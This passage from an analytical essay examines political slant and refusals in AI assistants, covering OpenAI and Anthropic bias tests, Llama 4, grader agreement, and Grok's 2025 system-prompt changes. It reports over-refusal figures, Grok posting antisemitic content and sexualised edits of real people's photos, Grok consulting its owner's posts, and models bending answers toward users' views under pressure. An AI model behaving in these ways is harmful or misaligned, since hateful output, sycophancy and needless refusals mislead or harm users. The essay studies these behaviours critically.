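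The liberal and conservative questions also ask about different things. On the border, the mild liberal question asks why conservatives oppose immigrants, while the mild conservative one asks about the costs of an open border. A model could reasonably answer these at different lengths and with different evidence. OpenAI's test is therefore better at detecting bias in how a single reply is written, and Anthropic's is better at detecting unequal help for the two sides.

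Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objected that OpenAI never defines "bias" and that its axes mostly concern how ChatGPT behaves towards the user. Three of the five axes do, but asymmetric coverage concerns which views and facts an answer includes, and a refusal denies the user an answer. A more serious problem is that OpenAI published only a simplified version of its grader's instructions. Anthropic released all its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat its test much more easily.

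OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. If one reply in 1,000 concerned a political question, 0.01% of all replies would be 10% of the political ones. If one in 100 did, it would be 1%. OpenAI attributes the low estimate partly to the rarity of slanted questions but doesn't report how many of the sampled replies were political, so the figure can't show how often a political question gets a biased answer.

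These scores are compatible with The Washington Post's finding that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in most of its 30-word answers, because the Post used a later model and a much tighter length limit. OpenAI's published scores cover GPT-5 and earlier models, which newer models have since replaced. The October 2026 update to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) concerns a different problem, helping users find accurate registration deadlines and voting locations.

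### Two accounts of Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it acknowledged that leading models had historically leaned left and said it had reduced the problem. It reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3, and that unequal refusals had fallen below 1%. It also said Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean about as often as Grok and half as often as Llama 3.3. Seven months later, Llama 4 Maverick ranked last of six models in Anthropic's test, with a 9% refusal rate and only 66% of pairs rated even-handed.

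Both sets of figures can be right, because Meta's concern debated questions, while many of Anthropic's prompts ask for essays, jokes and persuasion. A model that will explain both sides of gun control may still decline to write a comic story against it. The definitions may also differ, since Anthropic's count includes some useful replies that avoid the task, which a stricter count would exclude.

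Meta's refusal figures also don't measure differences in quality between two completed replies, and these differences seem to explain much of Anthropic's result. If 9% of Llama 4's replies were refusals, at most 18% of the pairs could contain a single refusal. Since 34% of the pairs failed, at least 16% of all pairs would have failed even though the model refused neither request, presumably because one reply was better than the other.

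The results also depend on the grader's standards. An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 was used as an alternative grader, its verdicts differed from Claude's more for Llama 4 than for any other model. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply merely remarked that the issue was complex, or in which both replies were helpful but one had more evidence and a better structure. Claude failed these pairs. Anthropic's stated criteria require similar depth and evidence in both replies, which supports Claude's verdicts. Someone who wanted to know only whether Llama 4 would answer both sides could reasonably prefer GPT-5's.

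*Framing the Narrative* later found that Llama 4 Scout refused conservative users far more often than liberal ones, which complicates Meta's claim of balanced refusals. Meta may well have balanced refusals across political topics but not across users.

### Refusal as neutrality or as bias

The companies' scoring rules reflect an unresolved disagreement about whether an assistant can be neutral by declining to answer. Stanford HAI argues that true neutrality is impossible, partly because what seems neutral to one person will seem biased to another, and partly because a moderate opinion is itself a political position. The Stanford researchers compare ways to approximate neutrality, including refusal, which has the advantage of avoiding even a moderate position. OpenAI, however, lists unjustified refusal as a form of bias.

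They disagree less than this suggests, because OpenAI exempts refusals that have a valid reason and the Stanford researchers offer refusal as only one option among several. Refusal is a good approximation of neutrality when the user wants the assistant's opinion, but a poor one when the user wants information. If a voter asks which of two Senate candidates to support, the voter loses little when the assistant declines to choose but describes both. If the voter asks what each candidate proposes on taxes, declining still treats the candidates identically, but it withholds facts and probably hurts the less famous candidate, whose proposals fewer people already know.

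Anthropic's position falls between the two. Its test passes a pair of opposing prompts if the model declines both, but Anthropic says in its documentation that an unbiased model would ideally always engage with political requests unless they are harmful. One of the character traits the company has used in training since early 2024 conflicts somewhat with that ideal. In it, Claude says that it will not generate rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as political advertising. A model that applied this trait broadly would decline many of the test's persuasive tasks for both sides.

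A different weakness of OpenAI's rule is that the company could lower its bias score by rewriting its Model Spec, which determines which refusals are justified. Anthropic handles justified refusals in a separate election test, with 300 requests that break its usage policy and 300 that don't. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67% of the forbidden requests and refused none of the permitted ones. The test measures over-refusal directly, but it also depends on the company's own rules.

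Scoring refusals as neutral also makes a model's position look better established than it is. In an experiment on Catalan independence, Timoneda compared the positions in a model's answers with an average that scored each refusal as 5, the middle of the scale. Claude refused 96% of the time, so its average would fall within 0.2 of the midpoint even if every remaining answer were extreme. An average that close to the middle would reflect how often Claude refused rather than a moderate view on Catalonia.

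Developers can improve one measure while worsening another. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, built a test from 50 pairs of opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. They asked models to praise and to criticise both subjects in each pair. One score measures whether the tone and framing match across a pair, and another measures how fully the model helps. When they gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's public instruction on even-handedness, its score for balanced tone rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average of the two barely changed. Many replies went from fully to partly helpful, which users might not have welcomed, but a test of balance alone would have recorded only a clear improvement.

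### Companies that grade themselves

Both companies wrote their own prompts, tested their own models and used their own models as the main graders. Anthropic's results show no crude favouritism, since Gemini and Grok finished narrowly ahead of Claude. But a grader can favour its own developer's writing without anyone intending it. Amayuelas and colleagues measured this by comparing each grader's verdicts on its own replies with those of two other graders. Cohere's model passed pairs of its own replies 12.9 percentage points more often than the other graders did, while the graders from Google and OpenAI showed no clear bias in their own favour. The study did not test a Claude model as a grader.

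Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 agreed with it about even-handedness 92% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed 94% of the time. In a similar comparison, human graders agreed with one another 85% of the time.

The 92% sounds stronger than it is, because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the graders achieved:

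κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 92% observed agreement and 82% expected by chance, κ is 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56. Anthropic reports a κ of 0.55 for Claude and GPT-5 and describes this as moderate agreement.

People may disagree because they have different politics, and models trained on similar text may agree because they share the same blind spots, so the lower figure for people doesn't make the models better judges. If every grader model found arguments for gun control slightly more convincing than equally good arguments against it, the graders would still agree closely, but they would fail some fair pairs and pass others in which the essay against gun control was better. Comparing graders from different companies can't rule out a shared bias like this, but asking Republicans and Democrats to grade the same pairs could. Anthropic does not report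 its human graders' politics.

Human checks have at least clarified why grading models disagree. In the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, OpenAI's grader passed many more pairs than Google's. The researchers read 12 of the disputed pairs and agreed with Google's grader on 11. Typically the assistant had helped one side, but for the other it had changed the question or rebutted each argument it had been asked to make. OpenAI's grader passed these pairs because both replies were long, much as GPT-5 had done with Llama 4. Twelve pairs is a small sample, but two separate studies found the same pattern, which suggests that some graders count a long reply as helpful even when it isn't.

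Outsiders can also repeat the whole test, as Phan and colleagues did in 2026 using Anthropic's prompts. Their reported results use GPT-5.5 as the grader, so Claude was not judging itself:

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 10% |

Opus 4.7 scored five points lower than in Anthropic's own report, a modest difference that the grader or the set-up could explain. GPT-5.5 did not outscore its rivals, even though it was the grader. Grok 4.3 did far worse than Grok 4 did in Anthropic's test, so a good result for one of a developer's models is a poor guide to how its next model will score.

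The choice of prompts probably matters more than the choice of grader. GPT-5.5 passed 90% of Anthropic's pairs but scored 38.0% for balanced tone on the pairs that Phan and colleagues wrote. In one example, it declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a narrower critique, but produced a long list of charges against Christianity. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them does not measure hidden bias. The results do show that a company's model can score highly on the company's chosen test and still treat some matching requests very differently.

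### Equal help alongside a political lean

Even-handedness measures how well a model helps each side when a user asks for help. It doesn't measure which side the model picks when it has to choose, so a model could help both sides equally well and still pick the same one every time.

Phan and colleagues tested this by making models choose between US policy proposals, using 136 proposals in 18 areas such as healthcare and immigration. They placed each model on a scale with politicians, where negative numbers are closer to Democrats:

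| Politician or model | Position |
|---|---|
| Joe Biden | −9.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −5.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | +3.0 |
| Mitt Romney | +9.5 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude each passed 90% of Anthropic's pairs, but their choices put them on the Democratic side. Grok was closest to the middle of the scale but had by far the worst score for even-handedness. A good result on one measure therefore doesn't imply a good result on the other.

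The positions are approximate because another language model, Llama 3.3, supplied the politicians' preferences by imitating them, so the scale depends partly on how that model portrays each politician. The researchers also counted Claude's refusals as an even split between the two proposals, which would tend to pull its position towards the centre, and left out Gemini 3.1 Pro because it refused almost all the closest choices.

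Forcing models to choose can produce much starker results. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test by the research studio Convovo, which asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races and told them not to hedge. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

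OpenAI replied that the researchers had used developer access and that the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The objection is partly fair, because the website may add instructions and most voters don't tell the assistant not to hedge. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* has the same limitation, since it requires models to agree or disagree in one sentence without claiming neutrality. But a slant still counts if it appears only when a model is instructed to choose, and a developer who builds a voting guide with the same access could pass it on to users. OpenAI's own test would not have caught all of it, because that test excludes answers that draw on web searches, and the models in Convovo's study searched the web before choosing.

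Neither company's main test covers long conversations or what an assistant remembers about its user. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit by Princeton researchers designed to measure the effect of memory. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states put the same election questions to their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

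Pressure within a conversation can change both refusals and slant. In Timoneda's Catalan experiment, one model took a position only 19% of the time when first asked, but 95% and 97% of the time when the user pressed it again. Its answers then followed the user's view, averaging 1.74 for strong supporters of Spanish unity and 9.81 for strong supporters of independence. A test that stopped after the first question would have shown a model that usually declined to take sides.

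## What happens when a model is changed on purpose

Comparing one model before and after a known change is more informative than comparing assistants from different companies, which differ in so many ways that the comparison rarely shows why one leans further left or refuses more. Elon Musk's xAI has repeatedly altered Grok in public, and researchers have altered smaller models under controlled conditions. The experiments isolate causes much better but mostly measured only slant, while Grok's history involves both slant and refusals.

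### An assistant sold as "non-woke"

xAI launched Grok in 2023 as an alternative to assistants that its leaders considered too progressive. When an early audit found that Grok itself leaned left, the company promised to make it more neutral, according to Timoneda. By March 2026 it was making a bolder claim. Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, quotes a spokesperson who called Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence" and its answers "unfiltered".

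Musk's examples mixed up slant and refusal. He praised Grok as the only AI "that doesn't equivocate when asked if America is on stolen land". In his screenshots, Grok answered no and Gemini called the answer complex, but ChatGPT's short answer was yes and Claude also ended on yes, so both had taken a position that Musk didn't share. A second comparison, on whether Donald Trump is racist, was about refusal, since Grok said no and the other three would not answer yes or no.

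xAI had earlier given Grok permission to do what Musk was mocking. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces Grok 4's system prompt, which let the model ignore a user's demand for a particular format or a partisan response to a subjective political question, and pursue a "non-partisan viewpoint" instead. By March 2026 either xAI had dropped that line or Grok wasn't using it.

### The instruction changes of July 2025

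The best-documented changes to Grok are edits to its system prompt. In May 2025, it began making claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" made to the prompt on 14 May, and had given the same explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in the US tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI gave Grok a new prompt with an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). The prompt also included an instruction to assume that some media information was biased. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then called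 electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

*No Grok No* suggests that the answer may instead have come from a partisan source among the few that Grok looks up before it replies. Both explanations can be partly right, because an instruction to distrust the press could also affect which sources Grok relies on.

At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, a change to the surrounding software added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt, while the underlying language model stayed the same. Grok then published antisemitic posts, praising Adolf Hitler as an effective leader and calling itself "MechaHitler". According to a company statement reproduced in *Groks instructies*, xAI switched Grok off on X at 3:13 the following afternoon.

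xAI says that it tested the added instructions to find the ones responsible, and Willison (2025) quotes the three it identified. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok go along with earlier posts in a thread, hateful ones included, when it should have refused. Musk said much the same the day after the shutdown, in a post that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes: Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

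On this account, the episode was mainly a failure to refuse. Two of the three lines have no political content and could have led Grok to echo a left-wing thread just as readily. But the account comes from xAI, which had an interest in concluding that the episode was an accident. In the same set of instructions, xAI also told Grok that it was "maximally based" and should not blindly defer to mainstream authority. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* traced the whole controversy to Musk's attempts to build his own politics into the product. The "politically incorrect" permission was probably not enough to cause the posts by itself, because xAI restored it a week later, apparently without similar posts following.

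The 2025 changes can be roughly sorted by what they affected:

| Date | Change to Grok's instructions | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Unauthorised addition about "white genocide" | Political content |
| By 6 July | Distrust the media; don't avoid "politically incorrect" claims | Political content and limits |
| 7–8 July | Old instructions return, including to match the tone of a thread | Mostly limits |
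| 11 July | Act more independently; don't blindly trust mainstream media | Political content |
| 15 July | "Politically incorrect" permission restored | Political content and limits |

The permission to be "politically incorrect" is the hardest to classify. It loosened a limit by allowing Grok to say things it might otherwise have declined to say. But people mostly use the phrase for views that offend the left, so the permission also suggested a political direction.

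### How far the instructions moved the answers

The New York Times tested these changes by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. Because the reporters varied the prompt, the test is good evidence of the prompts' effects. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the results. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved right, particularly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

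xAI can hardly have wanted that second result. A single instruction to be "politically incorrect" evidently does not push every answer the same way, and an average would have hidden the leftward moves.

On one question, Grok went from refusing to giving a slanted answer. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok said under the May prompt that it could not answer "without neutral statistics", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Under the July prompt, it said that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". The July reply was therefore both less restricted and further to the right. It does not strictly contradict what Grok had said in June, because one side can commit more attacks while the other kills more people, but changing which figure an assistant mentions first can reverse the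 impression it gives. The Times counted movements to the left and right, so its count doesn't establish how many other answers began as refusals.

The Times also tested a business version without xAI's editorial instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The Decoder concluded that the public version's slant was deliberate. That is a reasonable inference about the prompt, though similarity to ChatGPT is a low standard of neutrality because readers often see ChatGPT's answers as left-leaning.

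Brookings, by contrast, attributed Grok's shift mainly to fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). It cites a July 2025 exchange in which Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer "idiotic" and wrote "Will fix in the morning". The next day's version named low fertility rates instead. A change that fast could just as easily have come from the prompt, and the Times test shows that prompts were enough to change many answers. On 12 July, however, Musk complained that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that "too much garbage" was coming in from the underlying model. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes the post.

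Later changes were harder to see. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer model no longer moved its answers on abortion towards liberal users but still moved them towards conservative ones, while its average position stayed flat. Although Grok is sold as unfiltered, Timoneda classes it as a "conditional engager" on abortion, meaning that it declines to take a position most of the time but follows the user's views when it does take one.

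### Limits with no political side

The dispute over Grok's sexualised images was almost entirely about limits. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of X had Grok edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in little or no clothing. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Two days later, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

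A developer can block such image edits without changing what its assistant writes about taxes or immigration, and women of any politics can be victims. The images are therefore evidence that xAI's limits were too loose, but they are not evidence of a political slant. Both disputes may have come from the same dislike of restrictions at the company, but xAI has not published enough about its decisions to confirm this.

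### Whether slant and refusals move together

Changes at other companies affected refusals and slant in different ways. Meta reported that both unequal refusals and strongly slanted answers fell with Llama 4. Mainstream models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accepted more requests in the 2025 free-speech test than in 2024, yet American readers still saw a left-wing slant in most leading models late that summer. When Phan and colleagues told Claude to be even-handed, its tone became more balanced but its help less complete. Grok 4.3 refused more than Grok 4 on Anthropic's test and was less even-handed, though different teams ran the two tests.

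Slant and refusals can therefore rise together, fall together or move in opposite directions, partly because the answers a model is newly allowed to give reflect whatever leaning it already has, as in the invented case of assistant B in the first section. If the developer changes that leaning at the same time, as xAI apparently did in July 2025, comparing results from before and after won't separate the two effects unless someone tests each instruction alone.

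### Models before and after post-training

To find out where a slant comes from, researchers often compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the assistant a developer made from it. Three such comparisons disagree about where base models fall politically. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that base models started further right and moved left with later training, according to *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024). Rozado placed base models near the centre, and Ceron and colleagues found that most leaned left.

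Much of the disagreement probably comes from how badly base models answer questions. Rozado used a program to match replies to the listed options. In a sample, its matches agreed with human judgments for 93% of replies from assistants but only 56% of those from base models. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that a base version of OLMo, an openly documented model, answered "no" to all 1,222 questions. After training to follow instructions, it still answered "no" to 1,156 of them. Such a model would be classed as right-wing on a questionnaire full of left-wing proposals, and vice versa.

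Measuring what base models write avoids part of this problem. In the follow-up study, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado listed 1,000 two-word phrases typical of each party in Congress, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "southern border" for Republicans, and counted how often models used them. He also had a model grade policy recommendations and descriptions of public figures. On all three measures, the base models leaned mildly left and the assistants leaned further left. Post-training may have strengthened an existing lean, or the lean may have been equally strong in the base models but harder to detect because their text was incoherent.

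Ceron and colleagues used a more demanding test in work revised in 2026. They gave each model 239 policy statements in six wordings, including a negated and a reversed one, so a model that always says "no" would contradict itself. With different instructions and repeats, that came to 2,160 answers per statement. The base version of OLMo 3 already had a clear position on six of the eight policy areas, and later versions leaned the same way.

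OLMo 3 is also unusual because its developers published the text for both stages of training. The researchers classified samples of it:

| Text used to train OLMo 3 | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training collection | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 to 1 |
| Filtered collection for late pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 to 1 |
| Example replies for post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 to 1 |
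| Preferred and rejected replies for post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 to 1 |

The post-training text contains less politics than the pre-training text, but its political content is much more lopsided. This suggests that, at least for this model, both the internet and the developer contribute to the slant, with pre-training setting its direction and post-training reinforcing it. The evidence comes from one family of models, and establishing a cause would require retraining the model with a different mix of political text to see whether its answers changed.

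### Training a model to lean left or right

Rozado ran a more direct experiment by retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo towards chosen political positions. "LeftWingGPT" was trained on text from publications such as The New Yorker, books by left-leaning writers, and synthetic left-wing answers. "RightWingGPT" was trained on text from publications such as National Review, writers such as Thomas Sowell, and synthetic right-wing answers. Each training set had 30,000 to 35,000 short texts. On the political tests, both models moved in the intended direction. A third model, trained on material meant to reconcile the two sides, scored nearer the centre.

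The experiment shows that a modest amount of post-training can give a model a political position, including a right-wing one. The training affected vocabulary less evenly than quiz results. In the follow-up, LeftWingGPT used far more Democratic phrases than Republican ones, while RightWingGPT used only slightly more Republican phrases than Democratic ones, possibly because the Democratic list contains more everyday phrases, such as "health insurance".

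More recent methods, such as PoliTune, adjust only a small part of a model. Alali and colleagues point out that such experiments reveal little about the leanings of the unmodified models that people use. Being able to shift a model easily also doesn't show how an assistant got its slant, and Rozado explicitly warned against reading the results as evidence that companies deliberately put politics into their assistants. These experiments measured the positions models take, so they don't show whether a model moved to the right refuses more left-wing requests.

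### Reward models and the truth

During post-training, developers adjust an assistant using scores from a reward model, a program that rates possible replies and usually learns from people's rankings. Fulay and colleagues gave three publicly available reward models 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

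They then trained their own reward models on true and false statements, such as science questions and everyday facts, to take people's preferences out of the process. They used four collections of statements and three sizes of model. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher, and larger models usually leaned further left.

The researchers found political content in about 2% of one factual collection and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training, so it probably doesn't explain the lean. Writing style is another possible explanation. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words such as "not", a model could learn to give lower scores to statements with those words. A very simple program that used only short runs of words showed a similar lean on one of the four collections, the facts that language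 models had generated, but no consistent pattern on the other three.

A third explanation is that the facts themselves favour the left. The results by topic support this less than one might expect. Adding the paper's overall effect to its effect for each topic gives the lean of the fact-trained models, where a negative number means that left-leaning statements scored higher:

| Topic | Difference in score |
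|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

After training on facts, the models' left lean was more than three times as large on labour unions as on climate change, and it reversed on the death penalty. If the training had worked by teaching the models to respect scientific consensus, climate change should have been near the top, since disagreement about unions is mostly about interests and values. The models may have learned to associate factual writing with left-leaning writing during pre-training. The statements could also be responsible, because GPT-3.5 wrote both sides of every pair and may have written the left's more convincingly. The researchers did not determine the cause.

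This work is from 2024, and the fact-trained models were small even then, with at most 6.9 billion parameters. The later study of OLMo 3 also found that post-training material can lean left, but it did not repeat the experiment of training models on facts. This method therefore has not been used to test whether truthfulness training moves a current assistant to the left.

Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that a model trained to be harmless and honest "must necessarily" lean left. Hagendorff reasons that developers train models for fairness, harm avoidance and agreement with expert evidence, which progressives emphasise, and not for loyalty, authority or tradition, which matter more to conservatives. On this view, calling the result "bias" is a mistake, and correcting it would make models less ethical.

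The first half of Hagendorff's argument plausibly explains how a slant could arise without anyone wanting one. The claim that a slant is inevitable is much weaker. Concern about harm isn't limited to one party, since opponents of abortion think it harms a child, and supporters of long prison sentences point to future victims. Fulay and colleagues' results on taxes and the death penalty went the other way. Google also trains its models to be harmless and honest, yet readers of both parties rated Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers as close to unslanted. Hagendorff also relies on Rozado's base-model results to claim that the lean enters in post-training, but Rozado called those results inconclusive.

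### What outputs can't show about intent

If an assistant writes warmly about trade unions whenever someone asks for a neutral essay on them, the slant could have any of four causes. Its training text may have praised unions. The people who ranked its replies may have liked warm essays, or guessed that their employer did. A written rule against demeaning workers may have had a broader effect than its writers expected. Or a manager may have ordered the praise. Each would produce the same essay, so asking for it a thousand times would establish the slant without showing its cause.

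In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a political question. When one user asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, it first reviewed Musk's posts on the subject, according to SpaceDaily. In tests by the news agency AFP, it referred to Musk on certain questions but not in most cases. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, the system prompt contained no instruction to agree with the owner, even though the searches look like the result of one. For contentious topics, the prompt told Grok to find sources "representing all parties".

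xAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, is that the model's reasoning went from having no opinion of its own, to being a product of xAI, to looking up what xAI or Musk had said. The company then added a line requiring "independent analysis". Willison had already suggested something similar, so the explanation is credible. It isn't complete, because xAI has published its prompts but little about its training data, and training could have encouraged the habit.

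A model can also treat users unequally without anyone having decided that it should. Timoneda notes that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published rules on politics explain how a model should treat someone whose politics it has inferred, so a model that answers conservatives less often than liberals may not be following any rule. Developers also increasingly use models to rank the replies that train other models, which makes the written rules' effect on behaviour less direct.

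Intent matters because people who call an assistant "woke" usually mean that somebody made it so. Trump's order also targets intent, forbidding developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments. The motive makes no difference to a user who receives a lopsided essay, but it matters more for blame and for the remedy. Better testing can catch an accidental slant, while a company that wants the slant will pass its own tests. Between these cases is a developer that has read years of published results about its assistant's slant and knowingly leaves it in place.

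A company's instructions to raters, its pre-release tests, and its internal messages about what to change would be better evidence of intent. By that standard, Grok is the clearest case of deliberate political adjustment, because Musk publicly objected to particular answers and promised to fix them, xAI rewrote Grok's instructions, and many answers then moved closer to his views. This does not show that anyone at xAI wanted the antisemitic posts. The closest progressive counterpart is Google's tuning of Gemini's images of people.
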